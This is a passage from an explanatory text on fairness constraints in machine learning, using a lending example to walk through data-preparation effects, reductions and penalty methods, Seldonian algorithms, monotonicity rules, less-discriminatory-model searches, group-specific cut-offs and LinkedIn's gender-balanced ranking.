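L_group has a weakness because it compares only averages. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every member of A scores 0.5 on each, while half of B scores 1 and 0 and the other half scores 0 and 1. The averages are 0.5 in both groups, so L_group is zero. A model that takes a weighted sum of these scores, as Zemel and colleagues' predictor does, will give both groups the same average output. But a decision tree could pick out every member of A by checking whether the first score is 0.5. If another team in the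 company fed the representation into a more flexible model, the disparity could return.

Other methods train a second model, called an adversary, to predict the group from the representation, and adjust the representation until the adversary fails. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested this on text in 2018. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representation could still predict the writers' demographic traits with accuracy well above chance. A company that relies on such a representation should therefore test it with several new classifiers, including some stronger than the adversary, and test it again when better classifiers appear.

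Hiding the group can also reduce accuracy more than simpler methods do. On census and German credit data, Feldman and colleagues found that repairing the inputs gave better accuracy than Zemel and colleagues' method at the same level of fairness. Some of that advantage may have come from the classifiers' settings, because even on unrepaired data, Feldman and colleagues' logistic regression did better than the baseline version in the earlier work.

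### How routine preparation changes the result

Most data preparation is done without fairness in mind, but *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) lists cleaning, combining datasets, and querying among frequent sources of bias.

Deleting incomplete rows is a common example. Suppose the lender has no income record for 60 people in A, of whom 30 would repay, and for 120 in B, of whom 72 would repay. Many reliable borrowers in B have no record because they receive their wages in cash. Without those rows, the repayment rate is 61.1% in A and 31.4% in B. The deletion alone has widened the gap in the training data from 20 points to almost 30.

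The lender could fill in the missing incomes instead. An average across all applicants would mostly reflect A, the larger group, and might be far from typical for B. A separate "missing" category avoids inventing a value, but it can become a proxy for group membership. In one widely used census dataset, country of birth is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

Outlier removal has a similar problem, since a rule such as "more than three standard deviations from the average" can flag values that are unusual overall but normal in a smaller group. Resampling by copying the records of 200 people in B would make the two groups equal in size, but B's repayment rate would still be about 40%, so the link between group and outcome would remain. If the lender makes the copies before setting aside test data, some people will appear in both the training and test data,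 and the model will look more accurate for B than it is.

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) built *FairPrep*, a framework for testing data preparation choices, partly to prevent that kind of leak. Its users never get direct access to the test data, and it calculates fill-in values and scaling factors from the training data alone. It can also report results separately for people with incomplete records. Earlier fairness studies had often deleted those records, although a lender still has to give those people an answer.

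Schelter and colleagues used census income data to compare deleting incomplete rows with two ways of filling them in, across 530 runs. Only 14% of people with incomplete records had high incomes, compared with 24% of those with complete records. But filling in the gaps had no significant effect on the impact ratio between white and non-white people, and accuracy rose very slightly.

Other routine choices, such as tuning and scaling, mattered more. In 1,344 runs on German credit data, tuning the models' settings often made them more accurate and their fairness results less variable. Untuned models may therefore explain part of the variability that earlier studies reported for fairness methods. On the *Ricci* exam data, logistic regression often scored below 50% accuracy when the researchers did not rescale the inputs.

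Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues ran a much larger test for *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2024). They evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets covering income, credit and heart disease. For each combination of dataset, model type and cleaning method, they compared 100 models trained on cleaned data with 100 trained on uncleaned data. For missing values, "uncleaned" meant deleting incomplete rows from the training data. The table shows how often cleaning made a statistically significant difference for groups defined by one attribute, such as sex.

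| What the software repaired | Combinations tested | Equal opportunity better / worse | Predictive parity better / worse | Accuracy better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 108 | 14.8% / 37.0% | 30.6% / 22.2% | 43.5% / 13.0% |
| Outliers | 189 | 3.7% / 48.7% | 14.8% / 23.8% | 22.2% / 47.6% |
| Suspected wrong labels | 21 | 81.0% / 4.8% | 33.3% / 47.6% | 61.9% / 23.8% |

Outlier repair is the hardest to justify because it often harmed both accuracy and equal opportunity. The most aggressive detection rule, which flagged anything far outside the middle half of the values, did the most damage. Filling in missing values usually helped accuracy or left it unchanged, but made equal opportunity worse more than twice as often as better. Correcting suspected label errors made equal opportunity better more often than worse, though that result rests on only 21 combinations.

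The definition of the groups also affected the results. In comparisons between people advantaged on two attributes and people disadvantaged on both, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 51.9% of cases and worsened it in 5.6%.

These results are compatible with FairPrep's more reassuring ones. Schelter and colleagues measured the impact ratio on one dataset, whereas Guha and colleagues measured differences in error rates and precision on several. The larger study could also detect small effects because it compared 100 models on each side. Its percentages show how often fairness changed, rather than by how much. Neither study could check whether the repairs were correct, since nobody has a verified, error-free version of these datasets.

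A team can usually avoid the harm by checking for it. Guha and colleagues divided their results into 40 cases, each a combination of dataset, protected attribute, error type and fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning method did not make fairness worse, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. Automated pipelines normally choose the cleaning method by accuracy alone, so they can miss these methods. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) found that the order of the steps can matter as well.

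### Inspecting the preparation code

A preparation script may contain dozens of joins, filters and repairs, so it can be hard to see which one removed members of a group. Stefan Grafberger, Julia Stoyanovich and Sebastian Schelter built a tool called mlinspect to find out, and described it in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021). The tool works out the sequence of operations from the code, then compares each group's share of the rows before and after each operation. It tracks the group label even after the script drops that column, and warns the user if a share changes by more than a set amount.

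Alerts that check each step separately can miss a gradual loss. Suppose the lender wants an alert whenever a step reduces B's share of the data by more than a tenth of what it was before that step. B starts with 400 of 1,000 rows, or 40%. Matching applicants to a credit bureau's files leaves 582 people in A and 340 in B, a share of 36.9%. Deleting rows without an income leaves 540 and 270, a share of 33.3%. Neither step triggers the alert, but together they reduce B's share by a sixth. The lender should also compare the final data with the original.

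Once such a tool has found the step responsible, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Keeping all the lost rows may not be possible, for instance, if they contradict each other. *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs* (2024) addresses how to delete inconsistent rows while preserving each group's representation.

Counting rows also misses changes to the values inside them. Filling in 120 missing incomes in B with an average that is too low would leave B's share at 40%, but could make good borrowers look unable to afford their loans. To catch that, the lender has to compare the distribution of incomes in each group before and after the repair, and check the error rates of the finished model.

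## Constraints applied during training

Reweighing the data can leave an approval gap exactly as it was, because the lender fixes the weights before training and never compares them with the model's decisions. Training-stage methods measure the gap while the model is learning and keep adjusting until it is small enough. The lender still wants as few mistakes as possible, but considers only models that meet the fairness constraint:

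minimise error(h) subject to |s_A(h) − s_B(h)| ≤ ε

Here h is a model, s_A and s_B are its selection rates in the two groups, and ε is the tolerance. A constraint on true-positive rates has the same form.

### Putting a price on the gap

In the version of the lending example where repayment depends only on income, A has 400 high earners and B has 100. Among high earners, 76% repay, compared with 28% of low earners. A model that uses only income has four options.

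| Who gets a loan | Mistakes per 1,000 applicants | A's selection rate minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| High earners only | 260 | 41.7 points |
| Everyone | 480 | 0 |
| Nobody | 520 | 0 |
| Low earners only | 740 | −41.7 points |

If the lender tolerates a gap of 20 points, the best single model that qualifies approves everyone and makes 480 mistakes.

The lender can do better by putting a price λ on the gap instead of banning large gaps outright. The result is called the Lagrangian:

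L = mistakes + λ × (gap − 20)

Training becomes a game between two algorithms. The first, the learner, chooses the model with the lowest L. The second raises λ while the gap is above 20 points and lowers it while the gap is below 20.

When λ is zero, the learner approves only high earners, and the 41.7-point gap pushes λ up. L is 260 + 21.7λ for that model and 480 − 20λ for approving everyone, so the learner switches to approving everyone once λ passes 5.28. The gap then drops to zero, λ falls, and the learner switches back. Neither model solves the problem alone, but a random mix of the two does. If the lender applies the first to a random 48% of applicants and the second to the other 52%, the gap is 20 points and the lender makes 374 mistakes. Every high earner gets a loan, and each low earner has a 52% chance of one. λ settles at about 5.28, which means that tightening the tolerance by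 one point would add about five mistakes per 1,000 applicants.

### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turned this game into a general algorithm that reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training runs.

The developer first writes each constraint in terms of linear moments, which are averages of the model's decisions over fixed sets of people. For demographic parity, each group a has two constraints:

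μ_a − μ ≤ ε and μ − μ_a ≤ ε

where μ_a is the approval rate in the group and μ is the rate for all applicants. Equalized odds needs the same pair for people who repay and again for people who default. The four-fifths rule also fits, as 0.8μ_A − μ_B ≤ 0 if A has the higher rate. Predictive parity does not, because it takes an average over the people approved, and that set changes with the model.

Each constraint k has its own price. The algorithm keeps a running total θ_k, which starts at zero, and after each round adds the amount by which the latest model exceeded the tolerance, multiplied by a step size η:

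θ_k ← θ_k + η × excess_k

λ_k = B × e^θ_k / (1 + Σ_j e^θ_j)

Because θ_k is in the exponent, each addition to θ_k multiplies e^θ_k, so the penalty weight on a constraint that the models keep violating grows quickly. B caps the sum of all the penalty weights.

The learner can then find the best model under the current penalties by giving each training record a target and a weight. In the income example, one more approval in A widens the gap by a sixth of a point, and one more in B narrows it by a quarter of a point. If each point of the gap counts as 3 mistakes, an approval in A adds 0.5 to the loss and an approval in B subtracts 0.75. Rejecting a good borrower in B is a mistake and adds 1, while approving them subtracts 0.75, so the record has the target "approve" and a weight of 1.75, the difference between the two.

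| Training record | Target and weight at a price of 3 | Target and weight at a price of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A, repays | Approve, 0.5 | Either, 0 |
| A, defaults | Reject, 1.5 | Reject, 2 |
| B, repays | Approve, 1.75 | Approve, 2.5 |
| B, defaults | Reject, 0.25 | Approve, 0.5 |

With the higher penalty, the target for B's defaulters changes from "reject" to "approve", so the method can relabel records as well as reweigh them. Unlike the data-stage versions of those techniques, it revises the weights and targets after checking the previous model's decisions. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can then train the next model. The lender needs group labels for the training records but not for new applicants.

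The rounds end when neither player could improve its position by more than a small amount. For each applicant, the final classifier picks one of the models from all the rounds at random. With high probability, its error rate is within a small margin of the lowest achievable rate. For most kinds of model, this margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training records. The constraint holds to within a similar margin that depends on the size of each group. That margin is wider for the 400 people in B than for the 600 in A, and would be too wide to be useful for a group of 25. The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the best weighted model every time, which can't be guaranteed for a neural network.

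Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on US census, COMPAS, law-school and Dutch census data. It generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and a decision-stage method. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Most approaches removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where the error rate rose the most. These results are far more encouraging than the income example, where the constraint raised mistakes from 260 to 374. The model in that example used only one variable, so it could not identify the good borrowers among B's low earners.

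Random decisions are hard to defend to a rejected applicant, who could ask why an identical applicant got a loan. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a version that trains one model at each of many fixed penalty weights and lets the developer choose among the models. This works for two groups, where demographic parity requires varying only one weight. With four groups, demographic parity would require varying three weights and equalized odds six, which would take too many training runs. A single model may also be unable to meet the target, as in the income example, where no single model has a gap between zero and 41.7 points.

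### Penalties and adversaries

In a penalty method, the developer chooses a weight λ, adds λ × gap to the training error, trains the model, and tries another λ if the gap is still too large. In the income example this can never produce a gap of 20 points, because any λ below 5.28 leaves the gap at 41.7 and any λ above it removes the gap entirely. Models with more variables usually respond more gradually. Penalties also tend to rely on a smooth stand-in for the gap, because training proceeds by small adjustments and a selection rate does not change until somebody's score crosses the cut-off. A stand-in based on average scores can miss a gap in selection rates. For example, if half of A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in B scores 0.5, the average scores are equal, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves half of A and nobody in B. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth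 Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) sets hard limits on a smooth stand-in instead of adding a penalty, so developers don't have to guess λ, but they still need to check the actual selection rates.

Adversarial training uses an adversary, as learned representations do, but the adversary receives the model's prediction instead of the transformed data. Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell proposed a well-known version in 2018, which trains the model to predict the outcome well while keeping the adversary from guessing the person's group. If the constraint is equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so it can succeed only by exploiting differences among people with the same outcome. The approach suits neural networks because developers can train both models together. But a lender cannot easily translate an adversary's failure to beat chance into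 a five-point tolerance for differences between groups.

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted way to train neural networks under constraints. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, they built a benchmark from US census data and used it to compare three recently proposed algorithms that nobody had yet implemented.

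### Why a constraint can fail on new applicants

A model that meets its constraint on the training records may violate it on new applicants, even if they come from the same population. Suppose the lender's tolerance is 5 points and it has 20 candidate models, each with a true gap of 8. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 3 points up or down, so each candidate has roughly a one-in-six chance of a measured gap of 5 points or less. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one candidate appeared to comply would be more than 95%. Training compares far more than 20 candidates and favours the ones that appear to comply.

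*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) tested several training-stage methods with neural networks on COMPAS data. All of them produced a larger disparity on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training records.

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) proposed giving the two players separate data. The learner fits the model to one half of the records, and the second player uses the other half to measure violations and set the penalty weights. A neural network may have thousands of parameters that can fit quirks in its training data, but the second player sets only one weight per constraint. The possible gap between violations measured on the second half and violations on new data therefore depends on the number of constraints and records, not on the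 complexity of the model.

They compared this with using all the records for both purposes, averaging over 100 random splits of each dataset. The table shows the worst violation of any constraint on new data, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Violation, no constraint | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in US communities | 30.0 | 2.2 | None | 17.3% | 19.9% |
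| Matching business records (Google) | 27.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Census income | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Separate data helped on three of the four datasets but raised error by 1.3 to 2.6 points. On COMPAS, the shared-data version met its constraint in training but removed less than a fifth of the violation on new data. The team deliberately used larger neural networks than the census and COMPAS tasks needed, so simpler models would probably benefit less from separate data.

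### Models that must pass a test

Separate data makes violations smaller on average, but the lender still does not know whether the particular model it is about to release complies. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that may decline to return a model at all. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The requirement is

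Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm returns, g is the amount by which that model exceeds the tolerance, and δ is the accepted risk of failure, often 5%.

The algorithm splits the data in two and uses the first part to choose a candidate that is accurate and likely to pass. It then uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound for the gap. If the bound is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

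Suppose the lender's rule lets A's selection rate exceed B's by at most 5 points. In the second part of the data, the candidate approves 47% of A and 45% of B, a gap of 2 points. The table gives two versions of the 95% bound, assuming 60% of the people are in A. The first assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples. The second uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need that assumption.

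| People in the safety test | Bell-curve bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 points: fails | 14.3 points: fails |
| 10,000 | 3.7 points: passes | 5.9 points: fails |
| 20,000 | 3.2 points: passes | 4.8 points: passes |

With 1,000 people, even a model with a measured gap of zero would narrowly fail the easier test. So a small lender might never get a model from such an algorithm, however fair the candidate models were.

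Thomas and colleagues used the approach to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference in average prediction error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with roughly 95% probability. In a second experiment, the team imposed five fairness definitions, one at a time. The Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five, while Fairlearn, a software package that implements the reductions method, violated at least one.

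Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D* repeats the comparison on 1,000 German credit records. The ratio between the shares of men and women rated high-risk had to be at least 0.9, and the Seldonian algorithm reserved 60% of the data for the safety test. It never returned a model that broke this rule, whereas Fairlearn's models often did at all four settings tried. But even with all 1,000 records, the Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned no model, which the tutorial counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned one would also have no recorded violations.

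The guarantee covers one attempt. If a team tests 20 non-compliant candidates on fresh data each time, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test data does not solve this, because the team learns from each failure what will pass on that data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a model trained by someone else's algorithm. A bank that buys a credit model could run the same statistical test and reject the model if it fails, but would have to ask the seller for a better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends the approach to training language models.

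### Rules on the shape of the score

Some policy rules concern how a model responds to an individual, and these avoid the problem of unseen data altogether. A lender might require that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. This is a monotonicity constraint:

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every d > 0

where z is income and x stands for all the other inputs.

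Models trained without constraints can easily break rules such as "better grades should not lower a student's score." Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. For some admission-test scores, it rated students with a grade average of 2.7 above those with 3.5. Another model, trained on data from Taiwanese credit-card customers, rated people five or six months behind on payments as safer than people two or three months behind. Only 122 training records were three or more months overdue, and the model had fit the noise in them.

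How the rule is enforced depends on the type of model. An additive model calculates a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Wang and Gupta stored each curve as 20 values joined by straight lines, and required the values to rise or stay level. If a training step produced the sequence 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, the software would replace it with the nearest permitted one, 0.3, 0.45, 0.45. A lattice model stores a score at each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. The corners might be the combinations of low or high income and short or long employment. The score at each high-income corner must be at least as high as the score at the matching low-income corner. In a decision tree, the training algorithm can discard any split on income that gives the higher-income branch a lower score, and limit later splits so that they cannot reverse the order.

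The rule then holds for every possible applicant, including kinds absent from the training data. Wang and Gupta found that imposing it had little effect on accuracy. On the law-school data, accuracy rose from 94.89% to 94.97%. On the credit data, with 24 inputs and six constraints, it fell from 82.0% to 80.9%. They attribute that drop to chance, though it amounts to about 70 more wrong predictions in a test set of 6,000.

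A shape rule does not close gaps between groups. Approving only high earners satisfies the income rule but leaves the 41.7-point gap. In data on school funding requests, a rule that favoured poorer schools reduced the largest shortfall in their selection rate from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, but the shortfall was already small. Shape rules are useful alongside a group constraint because they exclude absurd ways of meeting it. In the pricing game, once each point of gap counts as more than 6.24 mistakes, the model with the lowest total penalty lends to low earners and refuses high earners, which the income rule would forbid.

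The rule applies only when everything else stays the same. If the lender's inputs include the share of income that goes on debt repayments, a raise changes that share as well as income, so the developer has to constrain both. The rule has no meaning for inputs without a natural order, such as addresses or photographs.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also leave the training method alone and compare many finished models. This works because many models can be about equally accurate but make different decisions, a property called model multiplicity. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that retraining after changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the process, can produce a similarly accurate model with a materially different disparate impact. *The Legal Duty to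 Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that companies should therefore have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

The lender first has to decide how much accuracy an alternative may lose, which US law leaves open. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that few financial institutions apply rigid rules, but that three thresholds recur. An alternative may qualify if it is within one or two percentage points of the current model, if it falls within the confidence interval of the current model's performance, or if it still beats an earlier version of the system. Under the second threshold, a lender with less test data would have to accept less accurate alternatives, because its confidence interval is wider. The model in the lending example is right for 83.4%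 of applicants, give or take about 2.3 points when tested on 1,000 cases and 0.7 points on 10,000.

In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun proposed an exact search for less discriminatory linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Their method minimises the disparity subject to hard limits on performance, and either finds a less discriminatory model or proves that no such linear model exists. That proof would help a lender in court, but it does not extend to other kinds of model. Automated machine-learning tools can search more widely, across model types and settings. Weerts and colleagues explain that some of these tools look for the set of models that cannot be made fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. The tools mostly cover the modelling stage, so they would miss an alternative that depends on predicting a different outcome.

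Retraining can never prove that a lender has found the best model, so the lender needs a reason to stop searching. Hays and colleagues treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the developer gathers evidence that further search is unlikely to bring a meaningful improvement. They tested their method on credit and housing data. Such evidence is possible because improvements become rarer as the search continues. If every retrained model is an independent draw from the same process, the hundredth has a 1% chance of having the smallest disparity so far. This calculation does not apply to models from a different process, such as one with new variables.

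Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap also risks the overfitting described earlier. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, warn against comparing alternatives without held-out data. With hindsight, a plaintiff's expert could always write a rule that approved exactly the past applicants who repaid. Both the company and the plaintiff therefore need to test their preferred model on records that were not used to choose it.

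Even a successful search can look arbitrary to the people it affects. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes predictive multiplicity, in which models with the same overall accuracy make conflicting predictions about the same person. Two models that each make 166 mistakes on 1,000 applicants could disagree about as many as 332 of them, if they had no mistakes in common. Suppose the lender switches to a model that approves 20 fewer people in A and 20 more in B, with the same number of defaults. At least 20 people in A would be denied loans that the old model would have approved, although nothing about them had changed.

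The original model was no less arbitrary, since another random seed might have rejected the same 20 people. Choosing a model by disparity at least gives the lender a reason for its choice, but that reason concerns groups and offers little to an individual who was turned down. The lender could have a person review the applications on which its best models disagree. In the worst case that would be a third of all applications, and the reviewer's decisions would need the same checks as the model's.

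## Constraints applied to scores and decisions

A bank that buys its credit model usually can't retrain it, but it still decides which scores are good enough for a loan. Decision-stage methods therefore work with almost any model, though most need data on each new applicant's group.

### Group-specific cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds, also showed how to meet both by giving each group its own cut-off. In the lending example, the model approves 83.3% of the good borrowers in A but only 70% of those in B. Suppose the scores for B come in broad grades. Lowering B's cut-off by one grade would give a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, which overshoots. The lender can hit the target by using the lower cut-off for two thirds of group B, chosen at random, and the old one for the rest:

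TPR = ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 70% = 83.3%

FPR = ⅔ × 30% + ⅓ × 11.7% = 23.9%

| | Group A | B, old cut-off | B, lower cut-off | B, random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 330 | 140 | 216 | 191 |
| Approved and repay | 300 | 112 | 144 | 133 |
| True-positive rate | 83.3% | 70% | 90% | 83.3% |
| False-positive rate | 12.5% | 11.7% | 30% | 23.9% |
| Share of approved who repay | 90.9% | 80% | 66.7% | 69.9% |
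| Impact ratio | – | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The mix satisfies equal opportunity and happens to pass the four-fifths rule, but it nearly doubles the gap in predictive parity. With finer-grained scores, the lender would not need the lottery, because some single cut-off for B would give a true-positive rate of exactly 83.3%.

Equalized odds is harder, because the false-positive rates have to match too. Mixing two cut-offs can produce any pair of rates on the straight line between them, but nothing better. Both groups must therefore have rates that are achievable for the group with the less informative scores. Suppose a default costs the lender twice what a good loan earns, and only these two cut-offs are available for B. The cheapest solution is then to leave B unchanged and bring A down to the same rates, 70% and 11.7%. The lender would reject a random 16% of the people it now approves in A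 and approve about 1% of those it now rejects. In A, 48 fewer good borrowers would get loans, and nobody in B would gain one.

### Who gains and who pays

Under the equal-opportunity mix, about 50 more people in B get loans, of whom 21 repay and 29 default. Those who repay clearly gain, but those who default may end up worse off because their credit record is damaged. If a default loses the lender twice as much as a good loan earns, the lender's profit falls by about 13%.

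Hardt and colleagues defend this way of sharing the cost. Reliable borrowers in B lose out when the score predicts poorly for them, and they can do nothing about it. The lender can collect better data, and has a reason to do so if it bears the cost of its own uncertainty. However, it could also satisfy equal opportunity by raising A's cut-off until it turned away 30% of the reliable borrowers there. It could also pass the cost on by charging higher interest rates.

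The same paper estimates the cost of such constraints using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. It assumes that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means one default loses about as much as 4.6 good loans earn. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Among borrowers who would not default, the single cut-off made it much harder for Black borrowers to qualify than for white or Asian borrowers, and demographic parity reversed this difference.

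These statistics leave out facts needed to judge whether a correction is deserved. Suppose one lender's score combines financial activity with the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals the applicant's group. Correcting the score for group leaves only the financial activity. Another lender's score is simply wealth, which determines who repays and differs between groups. Correcting that score means marking people down for belonging to the wealthier group. Hardt and colleagues construct an example in which scores, groups and outcomes have identical statistics in both situations, so no test based on those three alone can tell the situations apart. They accept that the correction for wealth is a kind of affirmative action.

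### Decisions by lottery

A lottery is hard to justify to an applicant who loses it, and *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists further objections. Random decisions waste information, affect people by chance rather than because their cases are uncertain, and can make one group worse off without helping another, as in the equalized-odds example.

Lotteries sometimes do much better than fixed rules. In a small example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the only fixed rules that satisfy demographic parity are to approve everyone or nobody, and each is wrong half the time. A randomised rule is wrong three eighths of the time. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that in some cases no fixed rule can satisfy equalized odds. In one of its tests, a fixed rule reduced the violation from 1.0 to 0.34, while a randomised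 rule of similar accuracy reduced it to 0.03.

Lenders can often avoid the lottery by accepting a small gap. With a seven-point tolerance on true-positive rates, the lender in the example could use the lower cut-off for everyone in B, although a third of the people it approved there would default. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which a five-point tolerance is enough to satisfy equalized odds without randomising.

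A lender that keeps a random decision rule can at least make each applicant's result permanent, so that nobody gets a different answer by applying again. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) proves that replacing a random rule with a choice among a limited number of fixed rules always leaves some nearly identical people treated unequally, as any cut-off does.

Randomness in software can also make decisions hard to reproduce. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, got different decisions from identical runs of Fairlearn's cut-off tool. The tool chooses between cut-offs at random, using a seed separate from the ones Narla had fixed for the models. A lender that does not record this seed may be unable to reproduce a decision when an applicant complains.

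### Adjusting the scores

Calibration by group changes what a score means before anyone applies a cut-off. Suppose that among people with a score of 620, 75% in group A repay and 65% in group B. The lender replaces the score with 0.75 for those in A and 0.65 for those in B. A single cut-off of 0.7 would approve the applicants from A and reject those from B. The new scores are more accurate, but in this example they hurt group B, which equal opportunity would help. Hardt and colleagues therefore regard calibration by group as a sign that a score makes full predictive use of the protected attribute, not as a safeguard against discrimination.

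In 2017, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed how to equalise one error rate while keeping scores calibrated. Their method randomly selects a share of people in the better-predicted group and replaces their scores with the group's average. In group A, the lender would give each of these people a score of 0.6, deliberately ignoring what it knows about them. The scores would stay calibrated because 60% of a random sample of A repays.

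Reject-option classification changes only decisions close to the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. A lender might approve everyone from group B with a score between 0.45 and 0.55 and reject everyone from group A in that range. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) considers such methods a natural fit with treating similar people alike, because they can take individuals' similarity into account. In this simple version, though, two people with the same score in that range get opposite decisions if they belong to different groups.

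*CAFP* (2026) proposes a method that does not need the applicant's group at decision time. It queries the model twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the scores. If the model would score an applicant 0.7 as a member of A and 0.5 as a member of B, the applicant receives 0.6 regardless of group. This removes the model's direct use of the attribute, but a proxy such as district would still affect both scores.

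*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that, under predictive parity, the best rule for each group may be an upper limit on the score instead of a lower one. For example, a lender might have to refuse its safest applicants in group A to bring that group's repayment rate down to group B's.

### Constraints on rankings

Recruiters searching for candidates pay most attention to the top of a ranked list, so a constraint on the list as a whole would achieve little. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn applied a gender constraint to every position in its recruiters' search results.

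For each search, the system finds the candidates who match the recruiter's criteria and uses their gender split as the target. If a share p of them are women, the first k results must include at least p × k women, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. With 40% women, the minimum is one woman in the first three results, two in the first five and four in the first ten. Men have equivalent limits.

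The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm next adds that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate of any gender that has not reached its maximum. This always works with up to three groups. With four or more, several groups can reach a minimum at the same position, and there may not be enough places for all of them. LinkedIn used this algorithm partly because it was simple to build. Geyik and colleagues also tested a more complicated algorithm that is guaranteed to meet the minimums for any number of groups.

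In 2018 LinkedIn ran a three-week experiment with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received the adjusted rankings. The share of searches that met the minimum at every position rose from 33% to 95%. The company also measured skew, the logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the top 100 results to its target share. The average skew for the worse-represented gender improved from −0.259 to −0.011. With natural logarithms, which the paper's definition specifies, this is a rise from about 77% of the target share to 99%. (The paper's worked example uses base-10 logarithms, which would make the starting figure 55%.) The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively changed by no more than 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the system for all its recruiters worldwide.

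Geyik and colleagues applied the correction at the last stage partly because LinkedIn filters the list after the model has scored it, for instance by removing people who already work for the recruiter's company, and this filtering might undo an earlier correction. The experiment measured messages, not hires, so it is unclear whether more women got jobs. The target also depends on the recruiter's criteria, so if a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience and few women match, the system will show few women.

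### Whether cut-offs do better than other methods

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to adjusted cut-offs, a simple method that many researchers assumed must be inferior to changing the data or the training. Researchers usually required exact equality from adjusted cut-offs while allowing other methods some tolerance, and they compared methods built on models of different quality.

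Cruz and Hardt make models comparable with a step they call unprocessing. Suppose one model is 83% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates between groups, and another, trained under a constraint, is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is clearly better. Unprocessing gives the constrained model whichever group cut-offs make it most accurate, regardless of the gap. If its accuracy then rises only to 81%, its scores are less informative than the other model's. Adjusting the other model's cut-offs to produce a 5-point gap will probably leave it more than 80% accurate.

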